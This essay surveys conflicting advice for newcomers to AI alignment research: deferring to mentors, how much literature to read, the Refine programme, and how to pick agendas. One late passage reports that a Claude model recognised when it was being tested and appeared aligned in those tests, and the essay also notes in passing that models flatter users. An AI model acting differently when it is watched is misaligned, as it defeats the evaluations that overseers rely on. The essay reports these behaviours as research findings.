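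Wentworth tried this approach with about a dozen people on the MATS programme in the summer of 2022. He thought it saved the typical participant about three years, though he was judging his own teaching. *AFFINE*, a retreat for finding new ways to frame alignment, also relied on peers teaching each other. According to *AFFINE a retrospective*, a participant might plan to read a couple of papers and end up in an argument at a whiteboard instead.

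### The Refine experiment

In 2022 Shimi ran Refine, a three-month programme meant to produce researchers with unusual ideas. It was hosted by Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, and he explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Most training programmes paired newcomers with established conceptual researchers, and he thought the newcomers absorbed their mentors' way of seeing the problem. He also rejected the belief that a good conceptual researcher must know all the earlier literature. He argued that the field had more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas mattered more than complete knowledge.

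Five people took part, from August to October. Beforehand they read five posts by researchers with different views of alignment, including Wentworth. The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and ways of thinking about the alignment problem. For the remaining ten weeks, participants proposed ideas and discussed the ideas' assumptions and limits with Shimi, who acted as a generalist mentor. They either developed an idea further or wrote something about it and moved on to another.

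In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme zero out of five against his goal of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had moved into building up the field, and one felt the need to learn more before working on alignment. Shimi decided against running another group, partly because he had come to doubt that this was the right goal.

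The programme did achieve other things. Participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme.

Shimi gave several reasons for missing the target. He had advertised mainly on websites and in chat groups popular with people already interested in alignment, so he attracted applicants with similar backgrounds. He also thought each participant needed to improve on at least one trait that independent work demands, such as generating ideas or coping with its emotional and material difficulties. He concluded that the programme should have begun with more structured exercises, attempts to find flaws in models of alignment, and "a sweeping tour of the state of the art".

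That last recommendation is striking from someone who had set out to protect newcomers from other people's assumptions, but it rests on his own explanation of the result, which he never tested. Refine had five participants and no comparison group, and Shimi published his verdict a few weeks after the programme ended, which is very early to expect a new research agenda. Refine also wasn't a test of what happens when people ignore the literature, since two of the five had already engaged deeply with the field and two more had thought a lot about alignment on their own. The lack of radical ideas might mean that the participants knew too little about earlier work, or that they had all absorbed the same parts of it.

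Shimi's recommendations address both possibilities, because a programme could recruit people from distant subjects and then teach them what alignment researchers have tried. This is close to Wentworth's combination of outside knowledge and familiarity with past failures. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly suggested pairing experts with experienced people from other rigorous disciplines, but admitted to being one of those people and looking for an invitation.

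### What language models change

Language models have made it much easier to check whether someone has already tried an idea. In his 2025 guide, Nanda recommends using them to search for related work and to summarise papers that a beginner would otherwise skim. To catch invented claims, he suggests asking for supporting quotations and checking that they are real, or giving the answer to a second model to criticise, though he admits he often doesn't bother. For the few papers that matter most, he still wants people to read the paper itself, with a model open to answer questions.

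In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that people use the models too passively. Someone who asks for a summary can't easily tell whether they have understood the paper. He prefers to ask for exercises that test comprehension, or to summarise the paper in his own words and have the model point out what he missed. Because models tend to flatter the user, he pretends that someone else wrote the summary and wants brutally honest feedback.

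Nanda expected this part of his advice to become outdated quickly, and newer models have since replaced the ones he recommended. But the effect on the earlier calculation doesn't depend on a particular model. If a search that used to take two days now takes an hour, it is worth doing before even a short project, unless the project is purely for practice. Nanda similarly says that researchers now have much less of an excuse for accidentally repeating old work.

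Easily available summaries weaken Nanda's and Benson-Tilsen's reasons for reading little less. A beginner who can get a hundred summaries in an afternoon still needs a project to know which ones matter. And if nobody has yet stated the important problems of alignment, a model won't find them by searching existing papers.

Newcomers with a common first idea can probably gain the most from a model, because they can describe the idea and ask who has proposed it before and what the strongest objections were. But they may get a flattering but wrong answer that the idea is new, or treat the list of objections as final. Neal's worry about mentors applies here too, since a model can repeat a mistaken dismissal as fluently as a sound one. To find the flaw in an objection, newcomers will still have to read the original argument.

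## Should a newcomer defer to senior researchers or form independent views?

Newcomers can't check everything they read or hear, so they have to defer on some of it. They can still form an independent impression, the view they would hold based on the arguments alone. It is consistent for a newcomer to find the arguments for an agenda weak but conclude that it is probably sound because several experienced researchers are devoting their careers to it.

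Suppose an agenda is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A senior researcher judges such questions correctly 70% of the time and a newcomer 55%, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, the odds that the senior researcher is right are (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.55/0.45), or about 1.9 to 1. The newcomer should therefore give the senior researcher about a 66% chance of being right.

The newcomer's original impression is still worth sharing. If three researchers who are each right 70% of the time independently call the agenda sound, the probability that it is sound rises to about 93%. If two of them are only repeating the third, the probability stays at 70%. Someone who hears three verdicts usually can't tell whether they are independent, so a newcomer who presents a mentor's view as their own makes that view look better supported than it is.

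### Deferring about beliefs and about decisions

People can also defer to someone about what to do next without adopting that person's views. A student who thinks a supervisor's agenda is unpromising may still spend three months on a project the supervisor chose, because it will teach them to run experiments.

Nanda's own career began a little like this. He acted on other people's suggestion before he was sure of it, and used a gap year to check. He told 80,000 Hours that he came across the arguments about AI safety at about 14 and found them reasonable, but did nothing about them for years. When he later took a careers call with the organisation, he was annoyed that the adviser kept telling him to work on AI safety, but the call put him in touch with established researchers. He then spent the gap year on three internships at different labs, reasoning that he could stop if it was terrible.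 He didn't greatly enjoy any of them, but came away much more convinced that the problem was real and that he could do useful work on it.

Deferring to a senior researcher on a decision, such as which project to work on, is usually safer than deferring on what to believe, because a student can choose another project after a bad one ends, while an adopted belief can shape choices for years. But people who spend months on a mentor's project tend to pick up some of the mentor's beliefs.

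### Borrowing a mentor's judgement

Nanda argues for deferring early mostly on decisions, such as which project to work on. He regards coming up with good research ideas as one of the slowest skills to learn, because a researcher may need months to find out whether an idea was any good. He therefore tells beginners to get ideas from other sources, such as a list of suggested projects or a mentor. *How I Think About My Research Process* recommends leaning on a mentor for only the first project or two, and Nanda says elsewhere that researchers eventually have to learn to set their own priorities.

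In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah suggests a faster way to develop research taste. A researcher lists ideas and asks a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10. The two then discuss any ideas they still disagree about after some reflection. Olah accepts that a rating is less reliable than trying the idea, but a researcher can collect far more ratings. Someone who needs three months to test an idea would take five years to test 20, while a mentor could rate 20 in one meeting.

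Nanda recommends a version of the same exercise in which researchers rate their ideas privately before seeing the mentor's ratings. He also suggests that they write down questions before each meeting, predict the mentor's answers, and ask about any that surprise them. Afterwards, he says, they should put the mentor's reasoning into their own words and ask what they have missed.

These exercises train slightly different things. A private rating records the newcomer's independent impression, so any disagreement with the mentor can teach them something about the idea. Predicting the mentor's answer teaches them to model the mentor. Someone could get very good at this and still share all the mentor's mistakes, because they check their predictions only against the mentor's opinion. Olah has another exercise that avoids this problem. Researchers who brainstorm a lot have tens or hundreds of ideas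 for each one they try, and other people will sometimes try the rest. Researchers can then compare the published results with what they expected, which tests both their own taste and their mentor's.

Nanda and Olah agree closely here, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same conclusion separately. Nanda credits Olah with inspiring his exercises, and Olah hired him onto Anthropic's interpretability team.

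### What a mentor can and can't judge

A mentor's judgement seems most useful for prioritisation and research taste, based on Nanda's account of his own supervision. He told 80,000 Hours that he takes on about eight people at a time, puts them into pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code and hopes it isn't full of bugs. His guidance on priorities and taste takes him little time but would be hard for them to replicate. He considers pressing people to abandon a failing direction one of the most valuable things he does for them.

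The pair, meanwhile, spends the rest of the week with the code and data, and soon knows more about the specific problem than he does. A mentor in this position can probably say whether a project looks stuck, having watched many others get stuck. The mentor is less able to interpret an odd result, especially if it might come from a bug in code that only the pair has read, so a mentee who defers on that question is relying on someone with less information.

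Nanda also warns that many mentors are not great researchers, or have taste that doesn't suit mechanistic interpretability, and leaves it to newcomers to decide what to do about this. He advises people choosing a supervisor to ask that person's students in private how much supervision they get and what they gain from it. Asking them will reveal a neglectful supervisor, but is less likely to reveal one with bad taste, since the students may have learned their taste from the same person.

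Olah quotes two researchers who reject deferring to senior researchers. Machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy says that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody initially called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov tells students not to listen to established researchers, because graduate school is the one place where they can fail as often as they need to. He adds that students can use this advice as a reason to reject it.

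Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but points out the survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and succeeded are much more likely to be asked for advice than people who ignored good criticism and got nowhere. He also notes that researchers differ in how mature their taste is at a given stage, and suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive. Nanda's experience suggests that the group who would struggle is large, because he finds that people usually become confident in their ideas well before that confidence is justified.

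### What newcomers accept without noticing

Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to assume that they already defer on many important questions, work out which ones, and gradually stop by doubting those views and investigating them for themselves. He worries most about people deferring on background questions, which determine what they go on to investigate.

A newcomer who has absorbed the assumption that the first AGI will be built much like today's language models may go on to study those models with great care, repeating every experiment and distrusting every paper. They will feel independent, and on most questions they will be, but their daily work will never test the assumption that led them to study language models. Benson-Tilsen says people often go on like this for years, until they are too stuck in a research career built on the assumption to question it.

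Olah's and Nanda's exercises with mentors do little to prevent this, because a mentor and mentee who share a background assumption won't find it by examining where they disagree. Olah recognises that a researcher's taste is likely to owe a lot to their supervisor and collaborators. He suggests asking how one's own community has been wrong over the past few years, and stating the strongest version of a neighbouring school's view.

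Nanda supplies some evidence for Benson-Tilsen's worry. While discussing who should join AI companies that care less about safety, he told 80,000 Hours that he finds it hard to keep a view very different from those of the people around him. He can do it only with active effort, and he thinks people who are no better at it than he is probably shouldn't take such jobs. If someone with his experience finds this hard, a newcomer who plans to defer to a mentor for a year and then think independently may not manage the second part. Shimi had the same concern about mentors when he set up Refine, although keeping newcomers away from established mentors didn't produce radically new agendas either.

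How much a newcomer loses by refusing to defer depends on how much senior researchers know. They clearly know a lot about experimental technique, and a beginner who insists on rediscovering it will waste months. A newcomer gains much less by deferring on what would make a superhuman AI safe if, as Benson-Tilsen believes, nobody is close to an answer. Someone who thinks the field has made real progress on that question should defer on it more than Benson-Tilsen recommends.

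But his view of the field is also an answer to a background question, and his guide gives no evidence for it. A reader who stops trusting senior researchers because he says none of them is close is still deferring to a senior researcher on one of the most important questions.

Newcomers can also doubt too easily, like people who answer every argument by asking what alignment even is. Benson-Tilsen calls this the "Outside the Box" Box. One way to test a doubt is to ask what it would change. Someone who really doubts that AGI will resemble a language model can say what they would study instead and which current results would stop mattering. If the doubt changes nothing they plan to do, it is probably a way of avoiding a difficult argument.

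Self-interest can distort a newcomer's independent impressions even when they aren't deferring to anyone. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. A newcomer who wants a place with a particular mentor likewise has a reason to find that mentor's agenda convincing, and may honestly believe the arguments persuaded them.

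### Wentworth's two questions

Wentworth thinks the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field is having no view of what the main obstacles to alignment are, or of how their work would help to remove them. In *How to get into independent research on alignment/agency*, he recommends that newcomers start by asking what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them, two questions he takes from the mathematician Richard Hamming.

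Writing down answers to the questions makes hidden deference easier to see. For example, a newcomer might answer the first question with "interpretability" and notice that their only support for it is that a mentor works on interpretability. Wentworth warns that arguments found after choosing a strategy don't make the strategy any more correct. Only the process that led to the choice, or that might have changed it, counts. A newcomer who took an agenda from a mentor and then read the arguments for it has still mostly deferred, unless those arguments could have changed their mind.

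He also considers it very promising if a newcomer reads some existing alignment work and its strategy seems obviously wrong to them, in a way that wouldn't be obvious to a typical LessWrong reader. People with less unusual backgrounds will often feel the same certainty about something the field has already discussed at length. To tell the difference, newcomers need to know what typical readers already think, which is a reason to read existing work.

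Olah thinks nobody can develop taste without both theoretical knowledge and close contact with research, which is a reason not to insist on good answers to Hamming's questions too early. He has seen people try to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work, and suggests helping with someone else's project, which teaches a newcomer a lot without a long commitment. A newcomer could do this and still write down a provisional answer to the questions, then check after a few months whether it has changed and whether anything other than the mentor's opinion changed it.

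Wentworth's questions are for people who want grants to work independently, and he doesn't claim that everyone must answer them first. One researcher who replied to him started out hoping only to write helpful comments on other people's posts, and was later funded to do alignment research. A beginner on a three-day practice project can answer the questions later.

### Which senior researcher?

Senior alignment researchers disagree about almost everything that matters for choosing an agenda, so a newcomer who is advised to defer also needs to know whom to defer to. Choosing which of them to trust is itself a judgement about alignment, and newcomers often lack the knowledge to make it well.

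Wentworth has described a conversation about this with Evan Hubinger (evhub), an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications and defended the common newcomer ideas that Wentworth criticised. They have very different views of what matters most in alignment and expected to rank applications very differently, but they thought they would mostly agree on which ones deserved funding at all. Wentworth explained that money was plentiful at the time, so it made sense for each of them to support work based on views he considered probably wrong but still plausible. They would both reject applications with no plausible account of how the work could be valuable.

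Wentworth said this was speculation, and he and Hubinger didn't test it by scoring the same applications. If it is right, newcomers can expect senior researchers to give fairly consistent answers about whether a plan is worth trying, but not about which plan is best. The agreement would also matter less if money became scarce. A funder who can support most plausible applications needs only a minimum standard, but one who can support a tenth of them has to rank them, and Wentworth and Hubinger expected their rankings to differ.

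A grant is therefore weak evidence that the funder believes in the agenda. Funders also rely on other people's judgement. In *How to get into independent research on alignment/agency*, Wentworth describes the Long-Term Future Fund as the best source of grants for such work in 2021. He summarises one of its managers as saying that successful applicants usually wrote an unusually clear application, had a reference from someone the managers trusted, or had posted work online that showed they understood the problem. The reference is the easiest of these for someone who has worked closely with an established researcher. Newcomers who work independently will usually have to rely on their writing.

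A researcher's expertise is also narrower than their reputation. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he won't say publicly when he expects AGI to arrive or how likely he thinks catastrophe is, because he finds that people anchor too much on what someone prominent says without asking whether being good at interpretability means he knows anything about forecasting. By the same reasoning, a newcomer might defer to him on how to test a claim about a model's internals but give his opinion on timelines no special weight.

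### When the better bet is not the better choice

Even a newcomer who found the right person to trust and got a correct answer might not want to act on it. Suppose four researchers are choosing between agendas A and B, which have independent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 of being workable. If an agenda is workable, each researcher on it independently has a 0.5 chance of making it succeed. An agenda with probability *p* of being workable and *n* researchers therefore succeeds with probability *p*(1 − 0.5ⁿ).

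| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.28 |

For instance, with three researchers on A and one on B, A succeeds with probability 0.525 and B with probability 0.15. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.475 × 0.85), or about 0.60.

If all four newcomers ask the same well-informed senior researcher which agenda is more likely to work, the researcher will correctly tell them A. But if they all then join A, the field does slightly worse than if one of them had gone to B. The fourth person on A adds less than 0.04 to the chance of success, because the other three would probably have found a workable version anyway. The same person would add about 0.07 on B. A newcomer can therefore accept that A is more likely to work and still choose to work on B.

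The argument doesn't justify joining every neglected agenda. With three people already on A, the fourth does better to choose B only if its probability of being workable is above about 0.16. People attracted to an unpopular agenda probably overestimate its chances, so a newcomer who estimates B's probability at 0.2 should hesitate. If nobody were working on either agenda, the first two people should both choose A.

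Mentors can also change the answer. Suppose the newcomer would have a good supervisor on A and nobody on B, which lowers their chance of making B succeed, if it is workable, to less than one half. Joining A becomes the better choice once that chance falls below about 26%. Access to a supervisor is probably the strongest reason for most newcomers to start on an established agenda, even if they believe the field needs more variety. They can learn to do research there first and will be more useful on B later.

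The example also assumes that one person can make progress alone. If every agenda needed at least two people, perhaps because researchers need someone to argue with, a fourth researcher who left for B alone would achieve nothing, and the chance of success would be 0.53 instead of 0.56. Two people moving to B together would still raise it to 0.57. A newcomer with an unpopular agenda might therefore gain more from finding one collaborator than from persuading a senior researcher that the agenda is right.

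Nanda reasons similarly about the whole field. He told 80,000 Hours that since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, safety researchers should divide their efforts between possibilities instead of acting on a single best guess. He would put quite a lot of effort into work that helps if AGI comes soon, and some into work that might take five years or more to become useful. He also wants more people who can set new research agendas, and thinks a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a company because students have more freedom. So although he tells beginners to lean on a mentor, he doesn't want them all to work on their mentors' ideas.

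### Hearing that an idea has already failed

Deference can also lead a field to abandon good methods when early results spread quickly. Suppose a method works, but a first test has a 30% chance of wrongly suggesting that it doesn't. If one senior researcher runs the test and everyone else accepts the result, the field loses the method 30% of the time. If four researchers each run their own test before hearing from the others, the chance that all four are misled is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But this requires up to three extra tests of a method that may turn out to be useless.

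The benefit shrinks as the test improves. If it misled people only 2% of the time, three more tests would save the method in at most one case in fifty, and the researchers would usually do better to accept the first result and move on. The benefit also disappears if the four tests aren't independent. Researchers who all copy the senior researcher's code or definition of success will tend to be misled together.

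When a senior researcher says "we tried that," it helps for a newcomer to ask how they tried it. If they ran a careful experiment that others have repeated, the newcomer should probably defer. If they spent one afternoon on a much weaker model, or relied on an argument that nobody has looked at closely since, trying again may be worth a few days.

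## Why do experienced researchers give opposite advice?

Advisers generalise from particular projects, people and years, so two careful advisers can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Newcomers can ask what experience advice about how to work is based on, just as they can ask how a researcher tested an idea that failed.

### How quickly the adviser finds out

Researchers learn how to work partly by watching projects fail, and they learn most from the failures that show up soonest. Nanda has his own team follow much the same two-week schedule he recommends to beginners, checking whether their curiosity has led to anything an objective test can confirm. A supervisor who did this with four pairs of people would make about 50 checks in six months. The most common mistake he would see is probably continuing a project for too long, so he would naturally recommend speed.

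Benson-Tilsen says in the comments under his guide that he can seriously investigate about one thing at a time, for months or years. He thinks the obvious way to test whether a newcomer can contribute is to pay them to investigate from scratch for one to four years. At that pace, he will see only a handful of results in a decade. The failures he describes, such as a career built on an assumption that nobody questioned, also take years to show, so a check every two weeks would not reveal them.

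Short feedback loops may also draw more researchers, and so more advisers, into fast work. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, recommends in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that people find out what suits them through work with fast feedback. A commenter who had left a job to do independent research expected people to drift towards small-scale experiments, especially mechanistic interpretability, once they realised how hard it is to work without feedback. If so, newcomers will hear "move fast" more often than "think for years" simply because more advisers do fast work.

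### How hard alignment is and how soon people need it

Slow work is only worth starting if there is time to finish it. Suppose that quick experimental work produces 1 unit of value a year, starting after six months, while slow conceptual work produces nothing for four years and then 3 units a year. If AGI arrives in *T* years and only value produced before then counts, the quick work produces *T* − 0.5 units and the slow work produces 3(*T* − 4), so the slow work is better when *T* is above 5.75 years.

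The answer also depends on how much the quick work is worth. An adviser who thinks it mostly misses the problem might rate it at 0.2 units a year, and would prefer the slow route if AGI is more than about 4.25 years away. One who rates it at 2 units a year would prefer the quick route if AGI is up to 11 years away. If both expected AGI in eight years, they would give the same newcomer opposite advice.

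Ngo says that PhDs take long enough, and AGI is close enough, that students should choose a supervisor who would be excited about work relevant to alignment. Benson-Tilsen imagines an approach that nobody knows yet and that would solve alignment within 50 years. This fits his view that stopping research on more capable AI matters more than alignment research, since slow work needs time that someone has to secure.

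Advisers also disagree about how far an alignment method needs to scale. Ngo recommends work on debate between AI systems. One commenter objected that debate works only if the AIs are really trying to win, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The commenter thought newcomers should study debate just long enough to notice that its assumptions are the hard part, then work on those. Someone replied that a method need only align an AGI that can then solve alignment for its successor. The first commenter answered that without an argument about when debate stops working, nobody can predict when it will fail disastrously. Anyone who accepts the reply could reasonably spend years improving debate, while the objector would have them leave after a few weeks.

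### Agreeing on method but not on targets

Even advisers who agree on how to work may disagree about what to work on. Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda, for example, starts from the guess that very different minds learning about the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree". If so, researchers may be able to find human concepts inside an AI.

Ngo originally advised people against the natural abstractions agenda, saying he had seen compelling critiques of its core intuitions and no compelling defence. He linked to two critiques, but a commenter pointed out that both critics liked those intuitions. The first concluded that abstractions were an important direction and that it was good someone was working on them. The second called the agenda "a fine dream" and said they had come up with it independently. The commenter agreed with most of Ngo's priorities, but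 thought the critiques made natural abstractions a better-than-average target for newcomers.

Ngo accepted the point and changed the wording. *AGI safety career advice* now lists the agenda among those he thinks many newcomers overrate. He withdrew his reason but still steers people away from the agenda. His new claim doesn't quite contradict the commenter's, since newcomers could overrate an agenda that is still better than average. The two still disagree about what the criticism means for someone choosing a project. If a critic likes a goal but finds the work towards it weak, one adviser may think a newcomer could improve that work, while another may see a reason to avoid it.

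People who work on the theory of agents disagree even more about targets. A commenter on *Challenges with breaking into MIRI-style research*, a post about the theoretical work associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that most people doing such research think most of the others "are going about it all wrong". The commenter attributed this to the lack of clear shared standards for evaluating work.

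Another commenter had the same experience on the forum, but much less so in academic-style papers about alignment. They thought social media dynamics rewarded finding fault with someone else's framework rather than building a useful new one, and said that after about 20 fault-finding posts, a reader can predict how the next will go. This is one person's impression of one forum, but it gives newcomers a reason to discount some of the disagreement they see there, since researchers who build on a colleague's work are less likely to post about it than those who disagree with it.

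### The reader the adviser has in mind

An adviser may give opposite advice to people at different career stages. Ngo sees many junior researchers who want to do conceptual research, and tells them to assume it is useless until they turn it into code or theorems. He makes an exception for threat modelling, the study of how AGI might lead to catastrophe, but thinks most of that is too vague as well. He says senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on work may be able to think mainly at a high level. Someone who heard only half of this advice might report that Ngo favours conceptual research, or that he opposes it.

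The reader's background matters too. Ngo says physicists and mathematicians often overestimate how much theory they need before they can start. He tells them that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough for deep learning research if they can also code. Wentworth tells newcomers to draw on unusual technical knowledge, and his own work uses statistical mechanics. A physicist could follow both, because Ngo is describing what it takes to run a first experiment and Wentworth is describing where original ideas come from.

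Ngo and Benson-Tilsen are harder to reconcile. Both address beginners, but Ngo wants them to do hands-on work before conceptual work, while Benson-Tilsen wants them to start with complete proposals for a safe AGI. They seem to worry that different mistakes will be permanent. Ngo expects juniors who begin with concepts to be steered away from useful work. Benson-Tilsen guesses that people who take a related job to work up to the deep questions usually adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation or spare time to investigate for themselves. He calls this speculation, and Ngo offers no data either. In principle, someone could check by following people who started each way for several years and counting how many could later do the other kind of work.

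Wentworth means some of his advice for a particular time as well as for particular readers. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he says that working on the field's most important problems is probably the advice that matters most for "marginal researchers right now", meaning roughly the next people to join. He is responding to what he thinks is by far the most common mistake among people who call themselves alignment researchers, which is looking for clever ways to avoid the hard parts. A reader who already works only on the hard parts would learn little from this advice.

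### What worked for the adviser

Advisers can also mistake what worked for them for what works for everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, describes how this happens in *Beware of Other-Optimizing* (2009). Someone reads nineteen web pages of advice on a problem such as saving money. Most of it sounds silly, and the pieces they try don't work. Then a twentieth method works, and they conclude that they have found the real answer and that the other nineteen were bad advice. But the failures may only show that different methods suit different people.

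Suppose there are 20 methods and each person has exactly one that works, with people spread evenly among them. Everyone who searches long enough will find their method and can give an honest, careful account of how it worked. But they have tested it only on themselves, and it won't work for 19 out of 20 listeners.

A board member at Yudkowsky's institute once told him that he didn't need a rise to keep up with inflation, because an online coupon service would cut his food bill. Yudkowsky's girlfriend tried it and gave up after a couple of weeks. Yudkowsky says he would have ignored the suggestion on a blog, but he took it seriously because it came from a friend, in person and with confidence. He later realised that this hadn't made it any more likely to work for him. A mentor's advice is likewise no more likely to work for a mentee just because it is given in person, unless the mentor has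 used what they know about the mentee.

Yudkowsky is especially worried about advisers with power. If a method takes willpower and fails, the adviser can easily decide that the other person is lazy and pressure them. He thinks very few people can tell when pressure would help, and asks advisers to accept "no" as an answer. Mentors in alignment often have such power, because newcomers need their references.

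One commenter partly disagreed. Other people's advice had worked often enough when they tried it to make experimenting worthwhile. They thought other people's methods were often a better guide than their own habits, especially when the adviser was skilled or had seen what worked for many people. Nanda has this last advantage over someone who knows only their own career, though he has mostly seen what works for people who were selected to work with him.

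In *Tips From the Top* (2022), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether skilled people give better advice, using a series of studies with 8,693 participants in total. According to *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*, an article by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science (APS), more than 1,100 people first learned about a game in which players have 60 seconds to make words from a board of letters. When asked whose advice they would want, they strongly preferred the best players.

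In the next study, 100 advisers played six rounds, wrote advice for future players, and rated it. The best players thought they had written the best advice. The researchers then randomly assigned another 2,085 people to play with or without advice. The advised group played one round, read the advice of a randomly chosen adviser, and played five more. They did better after reading it, but the best players' advice helped no more on average than anyone else's. A similar study with darts had similar results.

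Players still believed that the best performers' advice had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. To find out why, the researchers had two assistants who didn't know the hypothesis score the advice on seven properties, such as how clear, authoritative and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and it didn't correlate with how much the advice actually helped. According to APS, the researchers suspect that skilled performers no longer notice the basics, may not explain themselves well, and may offer more suggestions than anyone can use.

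Word games and darts differ from alignment research in important ways. The players learned their scores within minutes, and the studies measured improvement straight away, so they provide little evidence about advice that takes years to help. It is also fairly clear who is best at a word game, whereas alignment researchers disagree about whose work is good. However, the random assignment removes the selection that makes Nanda's record hard to interpret. The results give newcomers reason to be a little suspicious of their own sense that a long guide by a successful researcher has helped them.

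An adviser's route into the field can also affect which obstacles they consider useful. Under the post about MIRI-style research, the commenter who described the lack of shared standards also argued that newcomers have to find their own way because the research itself consists of finding new ways. The commenter added that an easier route would not select people suited to the work. Someone replied that some of the obstacles select mainly for people who have savings or live in the San Francisco Bay Area. People who got past the obstacles can't easily judge who is right, since they rarely meet the suitable people who ran out of money.

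Benson-Tilsen is more careful about his own route. He has suggested to perhaps ten people that they take some job, spend five hours a week thinking about AGI alignment from scratch, and do more if they make progress. He says he doesn't know if this has worked for anyone, except maybe a few people who ended up doing research at MIRI, himself included.

### Advice that loses its conditions

People usually shorten advice as they pass it on, and the conditions are the easiest part to drop. Benson-Tilsen advises "not reading very much more" directly after recommending Yudkowsky's less mathematical technical writing on AGI alignment, including a list of reasons to expect disaster. An enthusiastic commenter quoted the line on its own and took it to mean it might be best not to know too much about what others have thought. Benson-Tilsen had said that reading can't supply the answers, which is a weaker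 claim than that reading does harm.

Benson-Tilsen tells mentors that their advice should still work when sent through the "chronophone", an imaginary device from a Yudkowsky essay that lets a caller talk to Archimedes but transmits the way of thinking behind the words instead of the words themselves. By this test, a mentor who recommends deferring to a particular person on a key question is teaching the mentee to defer to someone on that question, which he thinks is probably wrong. He therefore suggests giving very motivated mentees firm but abstract advice, like a climbing coach who tells people to try more varied methods without telling them where to put their feet.

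Abstract advice avoids this problem but has few conditions to begin with. "Doubt your assumptions" doesn't specify which assumptions to doubt or when to stop, so people can think they are following it when they are only asking what alignment is. A mentor can correct the misunderstanding at the next meeting, but someone who writes a post usually never learns of it.

Short slogans can also hide disagreement. Wentworth and a commenter under *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* could both tell a newcomer to tackle the hard part, but they would mean different work. Wentworth, who criticised researchers for avoiding the hard parts, wants people to study the internal structure of AI systems. The commenter argued that anyone truly worried about badly chosen goals should do the hard work of helping people all over the world write better ones.

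### Advice that goes out of date

Advisers may contradict each other simply because they wrote in different years, and an adviser may also contradict their own earlier work. Nanda publicly contradicted his own in December 2025, when he announced that his team was turning to what he calls pragmatic interpretability. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into many features that people can interpret. They first tried to improve measures of how well the technique reconstructed a model. Nanda calls these measures pretty mediocre and doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

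He made more progress by asking what the technique could do. It was good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but simpler methods beat it when the team already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This experience led him to look for an objective task early in a project. A newcomer who copied what his team was doing in early 2024 would have followed a practice he now considers unproductive.

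The models changed too. Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in the company's tests. The researchers discovered that it had learned to recognise when they were testing it. They got it to behave as though nobody was testing it by using much the same simple operation as in Nanda's exercise with happy and sad prompts, but with one prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. Nanda says that researchers could not have studied this behaviour a year earlier, because models weren't capable enough to show it.

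If better models make a new experiment possible, people who earlier advised against it may have been right at the time, but if an adviser discovers that a method never worked well, the earlier recommendation was a mistake. Readers of an old post often can't tell which has happened. In 2023 Ngo listed mechanistic interpretability among the three most promising kinds of alignment research, and his favourite papers included one by Nanda and colleagues on how a tiny model does modular arithmetic. By 2025 Nanda counted work like that paper among the field's fads. He also expected his 2025 advice on using language models to become outdated quickly.

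Benson-Tilsen's guide should stay useful for longer than Nanda's, because he deliberately assumes nothing about how AGI will resemble current AI. But this also makes it harder to correct. Nanda can learn that he was wrong about a technique by testing it on a new model, while it is difficult to imagine an experiment in 2027 that would change Benson-Tilsen's advice.

### A test for real contradictions

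A reader comparing two pieces of advice can write down four things for each: the goal, the intended reader's stage, the feedback available, and the error the adviser wants to correct. If the lists differ, the reader should ask what each adviser would tell the same person with the same goal. The advice really conflicts only if the answers still differ. This comparison is more useful than saying "different things work for different people." The phrase is true, but Yudkowsky warns that people use it to protect bad ideas from criticism.

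The table applies this to Nanda and Benson-Tilsen. Nanda's column describes his advice to beginners.

| | Nanda | Benson-Tilsen |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learn to produce true and useful findings about AI models | Help solve the core problem of designing an AGI that does what people want |
| Stage | First weeks or months of research | Committed to the problem, at the beginning or later |
| Feedback | Experiments that take hours or days | Mostly the researcher's own attempts to break ideas |
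| Error to correct | Reading for months, perfectionism, staying with a failed direction | Absorbing other people's assumptions, choosing topics because they are easy to study |
| Advice | Move fast, read a little, borrow ideas from a mentor | Stay with basic questions, read a little, defer as little as possible |

Most of the advice that seems contradictory is compatible. A beginner could rely on a mentor to choose a two-week project and still refuse to take the mentor's word that AGI will resemble a language model. Someone could also run quick experiments on weekdays and spend a few hours at the weekend trying to break a proposal for a safe AGI, though they would have less time for each.

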